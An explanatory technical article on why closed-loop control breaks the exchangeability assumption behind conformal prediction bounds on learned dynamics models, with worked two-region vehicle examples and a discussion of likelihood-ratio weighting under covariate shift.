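# Why closed-loop control breaks the exchangeability that conformal guarantees on learned dynamics need

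## What does a conformal guarantee on a learned dynamics model promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts an error bound around a model's prediction, and the bound holds with a probability the user picks in advance. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s. It works for any model, good or bad, and needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Control engineers like it for that reason, because many of their models are now neural networks, and analysis alone rarely gives a useful bound on their errors.

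A learned dynamics model is fitted to data to predict a system's next state from its current state and action. For a car, the state might be its position, heading and speed, and the action its steering angle and throttle. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) trained a neural network as the dynamics model for a simulated quadrotor. It takes six state variables and two control inputs and returns the predicted change in state. Feeding each predicted state back into the network produces a forecast of a whole flight. The forecast will have some error, and anyone using it to fly near a wall needs to know how large that error is.

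As an example, a hypothetical vehicle drives in two regions, tarmac and gravel. The error in the model's one-step prediction of position is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 cm on tarmac, and between 0 and 40 cm on gravel. The behaviour controller, which drove the vehicle during data collection, spent 80% of its steps on tarmac and 20% on gravel.

### From past errors to a threshold

The version of the method that nearly everyone uses in control is split conformal prediction. It goes like this:

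1. Fit the dynamics model on one data set, then freeze it.
2. Take a second data set of n transitions (state, action, next state) that played no part in the fitting. This is the calibration set. Give each transition a score, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was. For the vehicle, the score is the distance between predicted and actual position.
3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest, where α is the failure rate the user will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. That value is the threshold.
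4. For a new state and action, draw a ball around the model's prediction with the threshold as its radius. This is the prediction set.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. For the vehicle, the threshold will be near 20 cm, because every tarmac error and half of the gravel errors are smaller than that, which is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 of all errors.

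The n+1 matters because the 90th smallest of 100 scores would cover a new score only 90 times in 101, or 89.1%, so the rule uses the 91st to reach 90%. With very few scores, the rank exceeds n and the threshold becomes infinite. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) gives the minimum number of scores for a usable bound as (1−α)/α, which is nine for a 90% target.

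### Why the threshold covers

The proof assumes that the calibration scores, S₁ to S₉₉, and the new transition's score, S₁₀₀, are all different and exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, which are not independent. Exchangeability is therefore a weaker condition than the usual assumption of independent draws from one distribution.

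When all 100 scores are sorted from smallest to largest, exchangeability makes S₁₀₀ equally likely to be in any place from 1 to 100. S₁₀₀ is at or below the threshold, the 90th smallest calibration score, exactly when at most 89 calibration scores are smaller than it, which puts it in place 90 or lower. The probability of coverage is therefore 90/100. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that, in general, coverage without ties equals ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is at least 1−α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n+1).

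The argument uses exchangeability only to claim that S₁₀₀ is equally likely to fall in any place in the list. The rest is counting, which holds for any hundred distinct numbers. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model, but a bad model leads to a large threshold. Exchangeability is also why the calibration data must be separate from the fitting data. A model tends to do better on examples it was fitted to, so calibrating on them would push S₁₀₀ towards the top of the list. The same would happen if a controller, by acting on the threshold, sent the vehicle onto gravel more often than before.

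### What the 90% averages over

The 90% in that proof is an average over draws of both the calibration set and the new transition, which statisticians call marginal coverage. But an engineer usually collects one calibration set, computes one threshold and uses it for thousands of steps, so they need to know what coverage that particular threshold gives.

If scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the distribution of coverage across calibration sets is known exactly. Suppose F(s) is the probability that a new score is at most s. The coverage for a given calibration set is then F evaluated at the 90th smallest score. Applying F to a random score gives a uniform number between 0 and 1, so coverage has the same distribution as the 90th smallest of 99 independent uniform numbers, which is Beta(90, 10). Its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is about three percentage points.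 About 46% of calibration sets produce a threshold that covers fewer than 90% of future transitions, and one in twenty produces a threshold that covers fewer than about 85%. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of this Beta distribution. How often coverage falls well below 90% depends on the lower tail.

Calibration-conditional coverage is stricter than marginal coverage. It requires that, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the resulting threshold covers at least 1−α of new draws. With n = 99, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this raises the threshold from the 90th smallest score to the 95th. The 94th is not quite enough, because it leaves a 6% chance that the threshold covers less than 1−α of new draws. On the vehicle, moving from the 90th score to the 95th widens the margin from about 20 cm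 to about 30 cm. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025), which studies robots moving among other agents, uses the conditional version because the marginal one strictly requires a fresh calibration set for every new prediction, which nobody has.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the conditional version for independent, identically distributed draws and warn that exchangeability alone does not guarantee it. Under exchangeability, the long-run share of covered points still follows the same Beta distribution across repetitions of the whole experiment, according to *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023).

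Neither version of the guarantee holds for each place separately. The vehicle's 20 cm threshold covers every error on tarmac but only half of those on gravel, which averages to 90% when the mix is 80% tarmac and 20% gravel. If the two regions are labelled, an engineer could compute a separate threshold for each, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues describe for a finite number of groups. Each region then has a smaller calibration set, with around 20 of the 99 scores here coming from gravel. When states vary continuously, no method can give a useful guarantee at every state without further assumptions.

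### One step or a whole run

So far we have assumed that the new transition is a random draw, like the 99 in the calibration set, but a moving vehicle's transitions depend on each other. Its position at step 12 depends on its position at step 11, and a large error on gravel tends to be followed by another, because the vehicle is still on gravel. Shuffling the steps of one run would make the vehicle appear to jump between surfaces. Successive steps are therefore not exchangeable in general, and 99 of them cannot replace the 99 random draws in the calibration set.

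The usual fix is to treat each complete run of the system, called a rollout, as one data point. The system is run 99 times under the same controller, each time from a freshly drawn starting state, and each rollout's score is its largest error at any step. The 99 scores are independent draws, even though errors within a rollout may depend on the state and on everything that happened earlier, so the proof still works with "rollout" in place of "transition". The conclusion is also stronger, because with probability at least 90%, the error stays within the threshold at every step of a new rollout. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) states its guarantee in this form for state-estimation errors. The guarantee is still marginal over rollouts, so it does not hold for a particular state or path.

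One-step guarantees remain common. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) bounds a single transition, assuming that calibration and test transitions are exchangeable. One way to satisfy this assumption is to calibrate on one randomly chosen transition from each of 99 independent rollouts. The 90% guarantee then applies to a randomly chosen transition from a new rollout. Over a 20-step rollout, it allows two misses on average, and they may well cluster on the gravel.

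One-step bounds can be combined into a bound on the whole run, but each step then needs a stricter bound. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which controls systems through a learned model of camera images, divides the total failure probability it allows equally among the steps. For 20 steps and a 10% total, each step gets 0.5%. The calibration set then needs at least 199 scores for the threshold to be finite, and on the vehicle the threshold rises to about 39 cm, close to the largest possible error of 40 cm. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) treats this sum over steps as the naive option and scores whole trajectories to get tighter bounds. If the vehicle's errors were independent from step to step, scoring whole trajectories would also give about 39 cm. It gives a tighter bound when errors within a run resemble each other, because the sum over steps then counts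 the same bad run many times.

### From a threshold to a safety margin

A shield checks a controller's proposed actions against a model and replaces those it cannot certify as safe. On the vehicle, the shield would run the model on the proposed action, draw a 20 cm ball around the predicted position and brake if the ball touched a wall. A planner can apply the same margin earlier, by keeping the whole planned path an extra 20 cm from every obstacle.

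Natraj and colleagues do this for complete plans. They grow each obstacle by the threshold, shrink the goal region by the same amount and give the altered map to an ordinary planner. The planner then keeps the predicted path farther than the threshold from every original obstacle, so the true path hits nothing if it stays within the threshold of the predicted path. It stays that close with probability at least 1−α, and therefore avoids every obstacle with at least that probability.

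For each planning problem, their score is the largest gap between the predicted and true paths over every plan that would succeed according to the model. A bound on that score covers whichever plan the planner eventually picks, including the more cautious plan that the altered map produces. Running every such plan is impossible, so they run ten per problem, which gives up some of that protection. In the quadrotor simulation, with 100 calibration problems and 100 test problems, the share of returned plans that reached the goal without a collision rose from about 80% at a 30% target to 100% at a 90% target. Without a margin, the same planner's share was about 55%. With larger margins, the planner also failed to find a plan more often. The probability is over draws of the planning problem, so results on a particular difficult map may be much worse.

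Hsu and Tsukamoto build the threshold into the control law itself. They start from a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is zero or positive exactly on the safe set. Ordinary barrier control permits only actions under which h falls no faster than the rate γh, with γ a positive constant, so that h never drops below zero. That test requires the true dynamics f. Having only a learned model f̂, they test the model instead and subtract a penalty:

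(∂h/∂x) f̂(x, u) + γh(x) − ‖∂h/∂x‖ q ≥ 0

Here x is the state, u is the action and q is the threshold, which is computed from rollout scores. Each rollout's score is the largest gap between f and f̂ over that rollout. The last term is the most that a model error of size q could reduce the rate of change of h. As long as the error stays within q for the whole run, any action that passes this test also passes the original one.

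### Where the theorems need exchangeability

The first assumption of Hsu and Tsukamoto's safety theorem is that the score of a newly sampled trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration scores. The new trajectory runs under a controller that must satisfy the inequality above, which contains q. The calibration trajectories could not have been run under that constraint, because q was computed only after they had finished. The assumption lets the control policy differ from one sample to the next, which would be harmless if every run, old and new, drew its policy at random from the same distribution, but a policy that depends on q is not drawn this way. Hsu and Tsukamoto note that a weighted form of conformal prediction could relax the assumption, though it would introduce a gap in coverage.

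In *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto (2025) assume exchangeability in the lemma that bounds their prediction error. Their controller pulls the true trajectory towards a reference path, and the conformal threshold sets the radius of a tube around that path. The planner then tightens the constraints on the path so that the entire tube satisfies the original ones. They acknowledge that this tightening may change the process that generated the calibration data and so violate the lemma's assumption. They suggest splitting the calibration data, using one part to set the tube and the other to recalibrate. This helps only if the rollouts in the second part are run under the tightened constraints.

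The experiments in the same paper do not show how much this matters. In one simulation, 96.7% of 245 test trajectories stayed in the tube, against a target of 95%, but the set-up as described has no obstacles to plan around. In the simulation with obstacles, of a small aircraft, all ten test runs stayed in the tube, but this would happen about one time in nine even if the true rate were 80%.

Chee, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Robustification of Model-based Controllers using Conformal Prediction*, call exchangeability a strong assumption for time series and do without it. They compute a weighted quantile of recent one-step errors, use it to tighten the controller's constraints, and guarantee coverage of at least 1−α minus a term for how far the scores are from exchangeable. They concede that this term may be hard to compute, so an engineer may not be able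 to calculate the bound even though it is valid. *Neural Barriers* (2026) also uses weighting, for the same reason. *Pixels to Proofs* keeps the assumption and tries to make it plausible by collecting calibration data from rollouts with randomised starts and goals. This makes the calibration data more likely to include the states the controller will visit, though not in the proportions in which it will visit them.

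*Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* gives the version of the requirement that an engineer can check. The calibration rollouts and the future rollout must come from the same closed-loop process, with the same distribution of starting states and the same controller, including any threshold the controller uses.

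## What breaks when a controller acts on the predictions?

A new controller changes which states the vehicle reaches and which actions it takes there. This can invalidate a guarantee computed from older data, even if the learned model and the physics stay the same.

To see why, write each transition as a state s, an action a and a next state y. Under the behaviour controller, the probability of a transition is a product of three factors:

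P_b(s, a, y) = d_b(s) × π_b(a | s) × K(y | s, a)

The first factor, d_b(s), is the state occupancy, or how often the system is in state s. The second, π_b(a | s), is the action choice, or how often the controller picks action a in that state. K(y | s, a) is the physical transition law, which gives the probability of each next state once the state and action are fixed. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, write the law for a deployed controller in the same form:

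P_t(s, a, y) = d_t(s) × π_t(a | s) × K(y | s, a)

K has no subscript because it does not depend on the controller; gravel is equally slippery whichever one is driving. The action choice differs between the two lines because a new controller chooses actions differently. The occupancy changes one step later. If both controllers start from the same distribution of states, only the action choice differs in their first transitions. From the second step on, different actions have led to different states. The engineer who wrote the controller knows its action choice, but its occupancy also depends on K, which the learned model only approximates.

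Now fix the model and a threshold q. Let G(q | s, a) be the probability that the model's error is at most q in state s under action a. G depends on the model and on K, so no controller can alter it. Coverage is the average of G over the states and actions that the controller produces:

coverage = Σ d(s) π(a | s) G(q | s, a), summed over all s and a

In practice, prediction errors vary from place to place, so coverage drops when a controller spends more time where the model is poor, even if neither the physics nor the model changes. If the errors had the same distribution everywhere, G would be constant and any controller would get the same coverage. In Mittal and Gupta's recordings of a robot arm, movement size and prediction error had a correlation of 0.8, and coverage fell from 90% to 55% when they shifted the mix far enough towards large movements.

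### A vehicle in two regions

For a second hypothetical vehicle, the model's error is uniform between 0 and 1 in region A and between 0 and 3 in region B, in units of, say, 10 cm. The behaviour controller spends 10% of its steps in B, and the calibration set is so large that sampling error doesn't matter.

A threshold q of at most 1 covers a share q of the errors in A and a share q/3 of those in B. Coverage under the behaviour controller is therefore 0.9q + 0.1q/3, or about 0.933q. Setting this to 0.9 gives a threshold of 0.964.

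The deployed controller spends half its steps in B. With the same threshold, coverage is 0.5 × 0.964 + 0.5 × 0.321, which is 64.3%. A bound that should fail once in ten steps now fails more than once in three. Restoring 90% coverage means covering every error in A and 80% of those in B, which takes a threshold of 2.4, about two and a half times as large.

| Share of steps in B | Coverage with threshold 0.964 | Threshold needed for 90% |
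|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.4% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 90.0% | 0.964 |
| 25% | 80.4% | 1.80 |
| 50% | 64.3% | 2.40 |
| 100% | 32.1% | 2.70 |

The loss of coverage comes entirely from the changed mix of A and B steps. The deployed controller has moved 40% of its steps from A, where the threshold covers 96.4% of errors, to B, where it covers 32.1%. This lowers coverage by 0.4 × 64.3, or 25.7 percentage points.

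More calibration data from the behaviour controller would not help, because a larger sample only estimates the 0.964 threshold more precisely. The stricter calibration-conditional guarantee helps a little, raising the threshold to about 1.5 and the deployed coverage to about 75% with 99 scores. This improvement is accidental, because the guarantee is meant to protect against an unlucky sample from the right distribution, and here the distribution is wrong.

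This is covariate shift, because the distribution of inputs (the state and action) changes while the distribution of the outcome (the next state) given those inputs stays the same. When the deployed controller is fixed before calibration, its inputs are also independent of the calibration data, and likelihood-ratio weights can then correct the threshold.

### When coverage is too high

The first row of the table shows the opposite error, where a controller that never enters B gets 96.4% coverage from a threshold meant to give 90%. The effect is larger for the vehicle on tarmac and gravel. Its 20 cm threshold covers every error on tarmac, so a controller that stays there has 100% coverage and drives with more than twice the 9 cm margin it needs.

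Shields and tightened planners can easily leave the margin larger than necessary, since they turn the vehicle away from places where the margin doesn't fit. If the model happens to be poor in those places, the remaining errors are smaller than the calibration errors were. The bound still holds, but the oversized margin can rule out a gap that the vehicle could have driven through safely.

Keeping a wide margin from obstacles does not necessarily protect against model error. If the margin rules out a narrow tarmac lane, the planner may take the detour over gravel, and coverage falls. Coverage of 96% in a log is not evidence that the threshold is conservative in general, because the figure applies only to the controller that produced the log. The same threshold could give 64% coverage with the next controller.

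### Dependence between the steps of one run

Exchangeability also fails between successive steps of a single run, even when the controller never changes. Scoring complete rollouts avoids this problem, but rollouts take a lot of resources to collect, so it is useful to know how much coverage an engineer loses by calibrating on the steps of one long recording instead.

Acting on the predictions often breaks very little, according to Barber and Pananjady (2025) in *Predictive inference for time series*. In their simulation, each error is a sum of recent random shocks, so errors up to t steps apart share shocks. They computed an ordinary 90% threshold from n successive errors and applied it to the next one. Across a million trials per setting, the shortfall in coverage looked proportional to t/n, and they then proved a bound of this kind for a wide class of processes. With dependence lasting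 10 steps and 1,000 calibration steps, the loss would be on the order of one percentage point.

In their proof, Barber and Pananjady measure how far a series is from exchangeable by cutting it in two. They delete a stretch of τ points at the cut, then compare the series with its two remaining pieces in the original order to the series with the pieces swapped. The switch coefficient is the total variation distance between the distributions of these two versions, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It is zero for exchangeable data. They average it over all positions of the cut. If dependence dies out within τ steps, the two pieces are almost independent. If the process is also stationary, meaning that all stretches of equal length have the same distribution, swapping the pieces barely changes the distribution of the series.

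A vehicle that keeps its behaviour controller may come close to satisfying both conditions, but changing the controller between calibration and deployment violates the second. The new score then has a different distribution from the calibration scores, and the switch coefficient cannot fall below roughly the difference between the two distributions, however long the recording is. For the two-region vehicle, that difference is about 0.27. More data can therefore reduce the effect of dependence between steps, but not the effect of a new controller.

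### A controller that uses its own threshold

So far the deployed controller could have been specified before anyone collected calibration data. Adding a conformal safety margin makes the controller depend on that data, because the margin comes from the calibration scores. The states the controller visits then depend on those scores too.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, named this situation feedback covariate shift. Their main application is protein design, where a model trained on measured proteins proposes new ones, but they also list autonomous driving as an example. Data show feedback covariate shift if the following three steps could have generated them:

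1. Nature draws n data points independently from one distribution, each with an input and an outcome.
2. Those n points determine a new distribution of inputs.
3. The test input comes from the new distribution, and its outcome follows the same law from input to outcome as before.

The rule in step 2 can be arbitrarily complex, provided it does not depend on the order of the data. A controller that uses the data only through a conformal threshold satisfies this condition, because the threshold is a quantile and quantiles do not depend on order.

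Feedback covariate shift differs from ordinary covariate shift in step 2, where a different sample would have produced a different test distribution. In ordinary covariate shift, the new distribution is fixed in advance and the test point is independent of the data.

Fannjiang and colleagues point out that data splitting removes the feedback. The model is fit on one part of the data, and the other part is kept for calibration. The test inputs still depend on the training part, because the fitted model determines where they come from. But given the training part, the model and the test distribution are both fixed, and the calibration data played no role in choosing them. The calibration data and the test input are then independent but come from different distributions, which is ordinary covariate shift again.

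For a vehicle, this means fitting the dynamics model on the first data set, building a planner on top of it, freezing both, and computing the threshold from the second data set. The argument holds if the threshold is only reported, but fails once the planner uses it as a margin, because the route then depends on the second data set too. The argument would hold again for a new threshold computed from a third data set, but not for the one the planner already uses.

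*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same boundary as one between descriptive and prescriptive uses of conformal prediction. Earlier weighted methods can describe the uncertainty of a given controller's actions. Using the resulting prediction sets to select the controller adds a dependence between the data and the deployed controller that those methods do not account for, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies.

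This dependence causes two problems. The first is a selection effect. Suppose the vehicle can enter region B only through a gap that the shield opens when the threshold is below 0.97. A calibration sample with unusually small errors gives a low threshold, so the gap opens and the vehicle enters B with too small a margin. A sample with large errors gives a high threshold, which keeps the vehicle in A, where it has little need for the extra margin. With 99 scores, a threshold low enough to open the gap is usually only a few per cent below 0.964, so the selection reduces the margin in B only slightly. High thresholds vary more, and about one sample in twenty gives a threshold above 1.3, but those samples keep the vehicle in A. The selection effect shrinks as the calibration set grows.

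The other problem is circularity, which remains even with unlimited data. A threshold is correct for the controller that produced the calibration runs. Putting the threshold into that controller changes how it acts, which changes the runs and therefore the correct threshold. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this change to the controller takes a system from always safe to never safe.

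The system has a single state x, which must stay at or above zero and starts at a random point between 0 and 1. The true dynamics are dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, where u is the action, but the learned model is dx/dt = u, so it gets the sign of the action's effect wrong. During calibration the controller always applies u = −0.3. In reality this pushes x up, so every run is safe. The model's error in dx/dt is large but stable, and the 90% quantile of the largest error in a run of length 2 is about 1.34.

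The deployed controller uses this number as the margin in a barrier condition of the kind that Hsu and Tsukamoto proposed. With γ = 0.5, the condition requires u to be at least 1.34 − 0.5x. The model predicts that such an action keeps x above zero, but it actually drives x down, and x falls below zero in every run. The model's error is at least 2.5 from the first instant, so coverage is zero. A larger margin would require a larger u, which would make x fall faster.

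The example rules out any general theorem that guarantees, without further assumptions, that a threshold remains valid for the controller built from it. Such a theorem needs an assumption that limits how much the errors can grow when the controller changes. Weighting could not help here either, because the calibration runs contain only the action −0.3 and the deployed controller starts every run with an action of at least 0.84. The example doesn't show how often real systems fail like this, and few engineers would deploy a model that steers the wrong way.

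A shield built on conformal prediction affects its own future inputs by design. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) built one for an aircraft that taxis by camera. Conformal prediction turns each image into a set of possible positions, and the shield permits an action only if it is acceptable for every position in the set. For a fresh image from the calibration distribution, the set contains the true position with probability at least 1 − α. The researchers want a guarantee for the images that the aircraft meets while it taxis under the shield, but the sets help determine which images those are. They observe that extending the guarantee to these images would be straightforward if the calibration data came from the same distribution as them.

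When a controller keeps learning after deployment, each new input may depend on all the data so far, including earlier test points. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) calls this multistep feedback covariate shift. A vehicle that recalculates its margin as it drives is an example, provided the physics stay fixed. The same problem arises in teams of robots. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that each update of the robots' margins changes their controllers and may therefore change the distribution of future scores.

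### When the surroundings react

Everything above assumes that K stays the same, which is reasonable for tyres on gravel but not always for people. Suppose a model predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second from the pedestrian's position and walking speed, but not from what the car is doing. If the car slows down, the pedestrian walks on and the error is uniform between 0 and 1. If the car keeps its speed, the pedestrian may hesitate or step back, and the error is uniform between 0 and 3. The behaviour controller slows down in 90% of encounters, and the deployed controller in 50%.

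The arithmetic is the same as for the two regions, with a threshold of 0.964 and a deployed coverage of 64.3%. But the pedestrians' positions and speeds at the moment of prediction may have exactly the same distribution under both controllers. The model's inputs then show no shift, and a likelihood ratio computed from them equals 1 everywhere and corrects nothing. The change is in the law from input to outcome. If x stands for what the model receives and a for the car's action, that law is

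P(y | x) = Σ π(a | x) K(y | x, a), summed over all a

The conditional law now depends on the controller π, so a new controller changes that law and the shift is no longer covariate shift. Adding the car's action to the model's inputs would make it covariate shift again, because the law given both x and a is K, which is the same for both controllers. Whether a new controller causes covariate shift therefore depends partly on the model's inputs.

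Much of the work on planning among people avoids the issue by assumption. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) assumes that the robot's actions do not change the distribution of the other agents' trajectories, and argues that this holds approximately for a self-driving car whose conservative driving does not alter what pedestrians do. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) makes the same assumption and states that its purpose is to prevent distribution shift and keep conformal coverage. But the threshold partly determines how conservatively the car drives. A planner with a smaller threshold passes closer to people, who are then more likely to react.

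In the car-and-pedestrian example in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), the pedestrian's next position depends on the car's state and action as well as on the pedestrian's own state and intentions, but the forecast of the pedestrian's path stays fixed. Recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car are therefore not exchangeable with what happens when the car accelerates. The safety margin around the forecast affects how the car drives, which affects how the pedestrian moves and therefore how large the margin needed to be. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a team of robots, where each robot is part of the others' surroundings and this loop can involve all of them.

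*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead supplies the missing input by giving the predictor the car's planned controls along with the current states of the car and the pedestrian. The paper assumes that the distribution of errors for a given input stays the same, so it can treat the remaining difference between calibration and deployment as ordinary covariate shift.

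A missing input need not involve another agent. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand et al., 2025) studies simulated robots whose dynamics depend on unobserved quantities, such as friction or mass, that can differ between episodes. Without this information, a model's inputs don't determine which transition law applies in a given episode. The method estimates a compact description of the current dynamics from recent transitions and uses it in the model's predictions.

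Adding inputs works only for influences that someone can record or infer. It would not be enough if pedestrians learned over several weeks that a new car always gives way and began to step out in front of it. Because they would be responding to the controller as a whole, the same position, speed and car action would lead to different behaviour than before. K would have changed, and no one could measure the size of the change using calibration data from the old controller.

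## How does likelihood-ratio weighting restore coverage for one-step predictions?

After the controller changes, the calibration errors from region B are still good examples of what happens in B, but there are too few of them, because the behaviour controller spent 10% of its steps there and the deployed controller spends 50%. An engineer can correct for this by giving each B error more weight and each A error less. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues proved in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) that this weighting keeps coverage at 1 − α or higher, even with a small calibration set.

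Their result for covariate shift applies to n calibration transitions drawn independently under the behaviour controller and one new transition drawn independently under the deployed controller. For a vehicle, these can be single transitions picked at random from separate rollouts. If x is the state and action together, the weight w(x) is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable x is under the deployed controller as under the behaviour controller. In the two-region example, the weight is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 in A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 in B.

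### The weighted quantile

Ordinary conformal prediction gives each of the n calibration scores a share of 1/(n+1). The last share belongs to the new transition. Its score is unknown, so the method places that share at infinity, which is where the n+1 in the rank rule comes from. The weighted version makes the shares proportional to the likelihood ratios:

share of calibration score i = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

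share at infinity = w(x) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

The threshold is the smallest number for which the shares of the scores at or below it add up to at least 1 − α. Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change the shares, so the engineer needs to know the ratio only up to a constant factor. Unlike the ordinary threshold, this one depends on the new state and action, because w(x) appears in the formula.

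When the two-region calibration set is very large, the share of the weight at infinity is negligible. The A scores make up 90% of the set and have a weight of 0.556 each, so they hold half of the total weight and the B scores hold the other half. Reaching 90% of the total takes all of A's half and 80% of B's, which puts the threshold at 2.4. The earlier calculation got the same threshold from the true error distributions, while weighting uses the behaviour controller's data and the two likelihood ratios.

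Tibshirani and colleagues tried the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections. They created a shift by resampling the test data with known probabilities. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted test points on average, and weighted intervals covered 90.8%. The weighted intervals' coverage varied more from split to split, because a few heavily weighted points determined the threshold.

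### Why these weights work

The proof replaces exchangeability with a looser condition. Data z₁ to zₙ₊₁ are weighted exchangeable if their joint density is a product of one weight per data point and a function g that does not depend on their order:

f(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁) = w₁(z₁) × … × wₙ₊₁(zₙ₊₁) × g(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁)

Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary exchangeability. For a change of controller, the calibration transitions have weight 1 and the new one has weight w(x). The function g is the density that all n+1 transitions would have had under the behaviour controller. Independent draws from different distributions fit the definition as long as the ratios exist, and some dependent data also fit it.

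Suppose we see all n+1 transitions in shuffled order, without knowing which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one. If the controller has changed, the probability that zᵢ is new is proportional to its density under the deployed controller times the densities of all the others under the behaviour controller. This equals w(xᵢ) times the product of all n+1 densities under the behaviour controller. The product of those densities is the same for every i and cancels, so the probability is w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of the weights.

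Suppose the shuffled set has two transitions from A and one from B. The B transition is the new one with probability 5/(0.556 + 0.556 + 5), or 82%. That probability would be 33% if the two controllers visited each region equally often.

Given the shuffled set, the new score is therefore a random pick from the n+1 scores, with probabilities equal to the shares. It lies at or below their weighted 90% quantile with probability at least 90%. This is true of every shuffled set, so it is also true on average. The engineer doesn't know the new score, so they put its share at infinity. This doesn't affect coverage, because raising a score that is already above a quantile doesn't change the quantile.

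### The ratio for a change of controller

Dividing the deployed controller's law for a transition by the behaviour controller's gives the weight:

w(s, a) = [d_t(s) / d_b(s)] × [π_t(a | s) / π_b(a | s)]

The transition law K appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the likelihood ratio, so it cancels. This leaves a ratio of state occupancies times a ratio of action probabilities, which is the form Mittal and Gupta derive.

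When both controllers act from the same distribution of states, the occupancy ratio is 1 and the weight is just the action ratio. This happens at the first step of a run, if runs start the same way under both controllers. It also happens if the behaviour controller drives up to a random moment and the deployed controller then chooses a single action. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster et al.) uses the action ratio alone in settings where each decision starts from a context drawn from a fixed distribution, such as medical questions given to a language model. A vehicle's current state, by contrast, depends partly on its last action.

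Suppose that at each step the vehicle either stays in its region or crosses into the other. From B, it crosses 45% of the time under either controller. From A, it crosses 5% of the time under the behaviour controller and 45% under the deployed controller. In the long run, the vehicle spends 10% of its steps in B under the behaviour controller and 50% under the deployed controller, as before. If the deployed controller takes over from the behaviour controller, the probability of being in B is 10% at the first step, 46% at the second and 49.6% at the third.

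Inside B the two controllers act identically, so the action ratio there is 1 and the weight of 5 comes entirely from occupancy. An engineer who used only action ratios would give transitions in A a weight of 9 for crossing and 0.58 for staying, so the average weight would be 1 in both regions. If the model's error depends only on the region, this weighting would leave the threshold at 0.964 and coverage at 64.3%.

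The engineer could avoid occupancies by multiplying the action ratios of every step that led to a state, but these products become unstable over long runs.

When Mittal and Gupta weighted their robot-arm data with the true likelihood ratio, coverage rose from 55.0% to 91.0%. They knew the ratio exactly because they produced the shift by resampling 192 recorded transitions, not by running a new controller on the arm. Like the wing-section experiment, this confirms that weighting works with the correct ratio, but it doesn't test whether anyone can obtain that ratio for a controller in sustained operation.

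### Infinite prediction sets

Of 40 calibration points from the two-region vehicle, about 36 come from A and 4 from B. Their weights add up to 36 × 0.556 + 4 × 5 = 40. A query in B adds its own weight of 5, which is 5/45, or about 0.11, of the new total. This share is assigned to an infinite score, which leaves only 0.89 for the calibration scores. No finite threshold can therefore reach the 0.9 level, so the prediction set contains every possible next state.

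The threshold is finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least w(x)(1 − α)/α, which is nine times w(x) for a 90% target. The weights average 1 over the behaviour data, so reaching that total takes about 9w(x) calibration points. A query with a weight of 5 needs about 45 points, compared with nine for an unweighted threshold.

The exact number depends on how many calibration points come from B. With 40 points, 79% of calibration sets give an infinite prediction set for a query in B. With 81 or more, none do, because even 81 points all from A would have a total weight of 45. With 99 points, about ten of them from B, the threshold is typically the second-largest B error, which averages about 2.45.

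An infinite set always contains the true next state, so it always counts as covered. With 40 points, a query in A usually gets the largest of the four B errors as its threshold, which covers nearly every error in A. Coverage is then close to 100%, but a shield could not certify any action in B. A weighted method's coverage is therefore hard to interpret without the share of infinite sets. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) reports that 38% of test points got infinite sets in a simulation with a strong shift and 500 calibration points.

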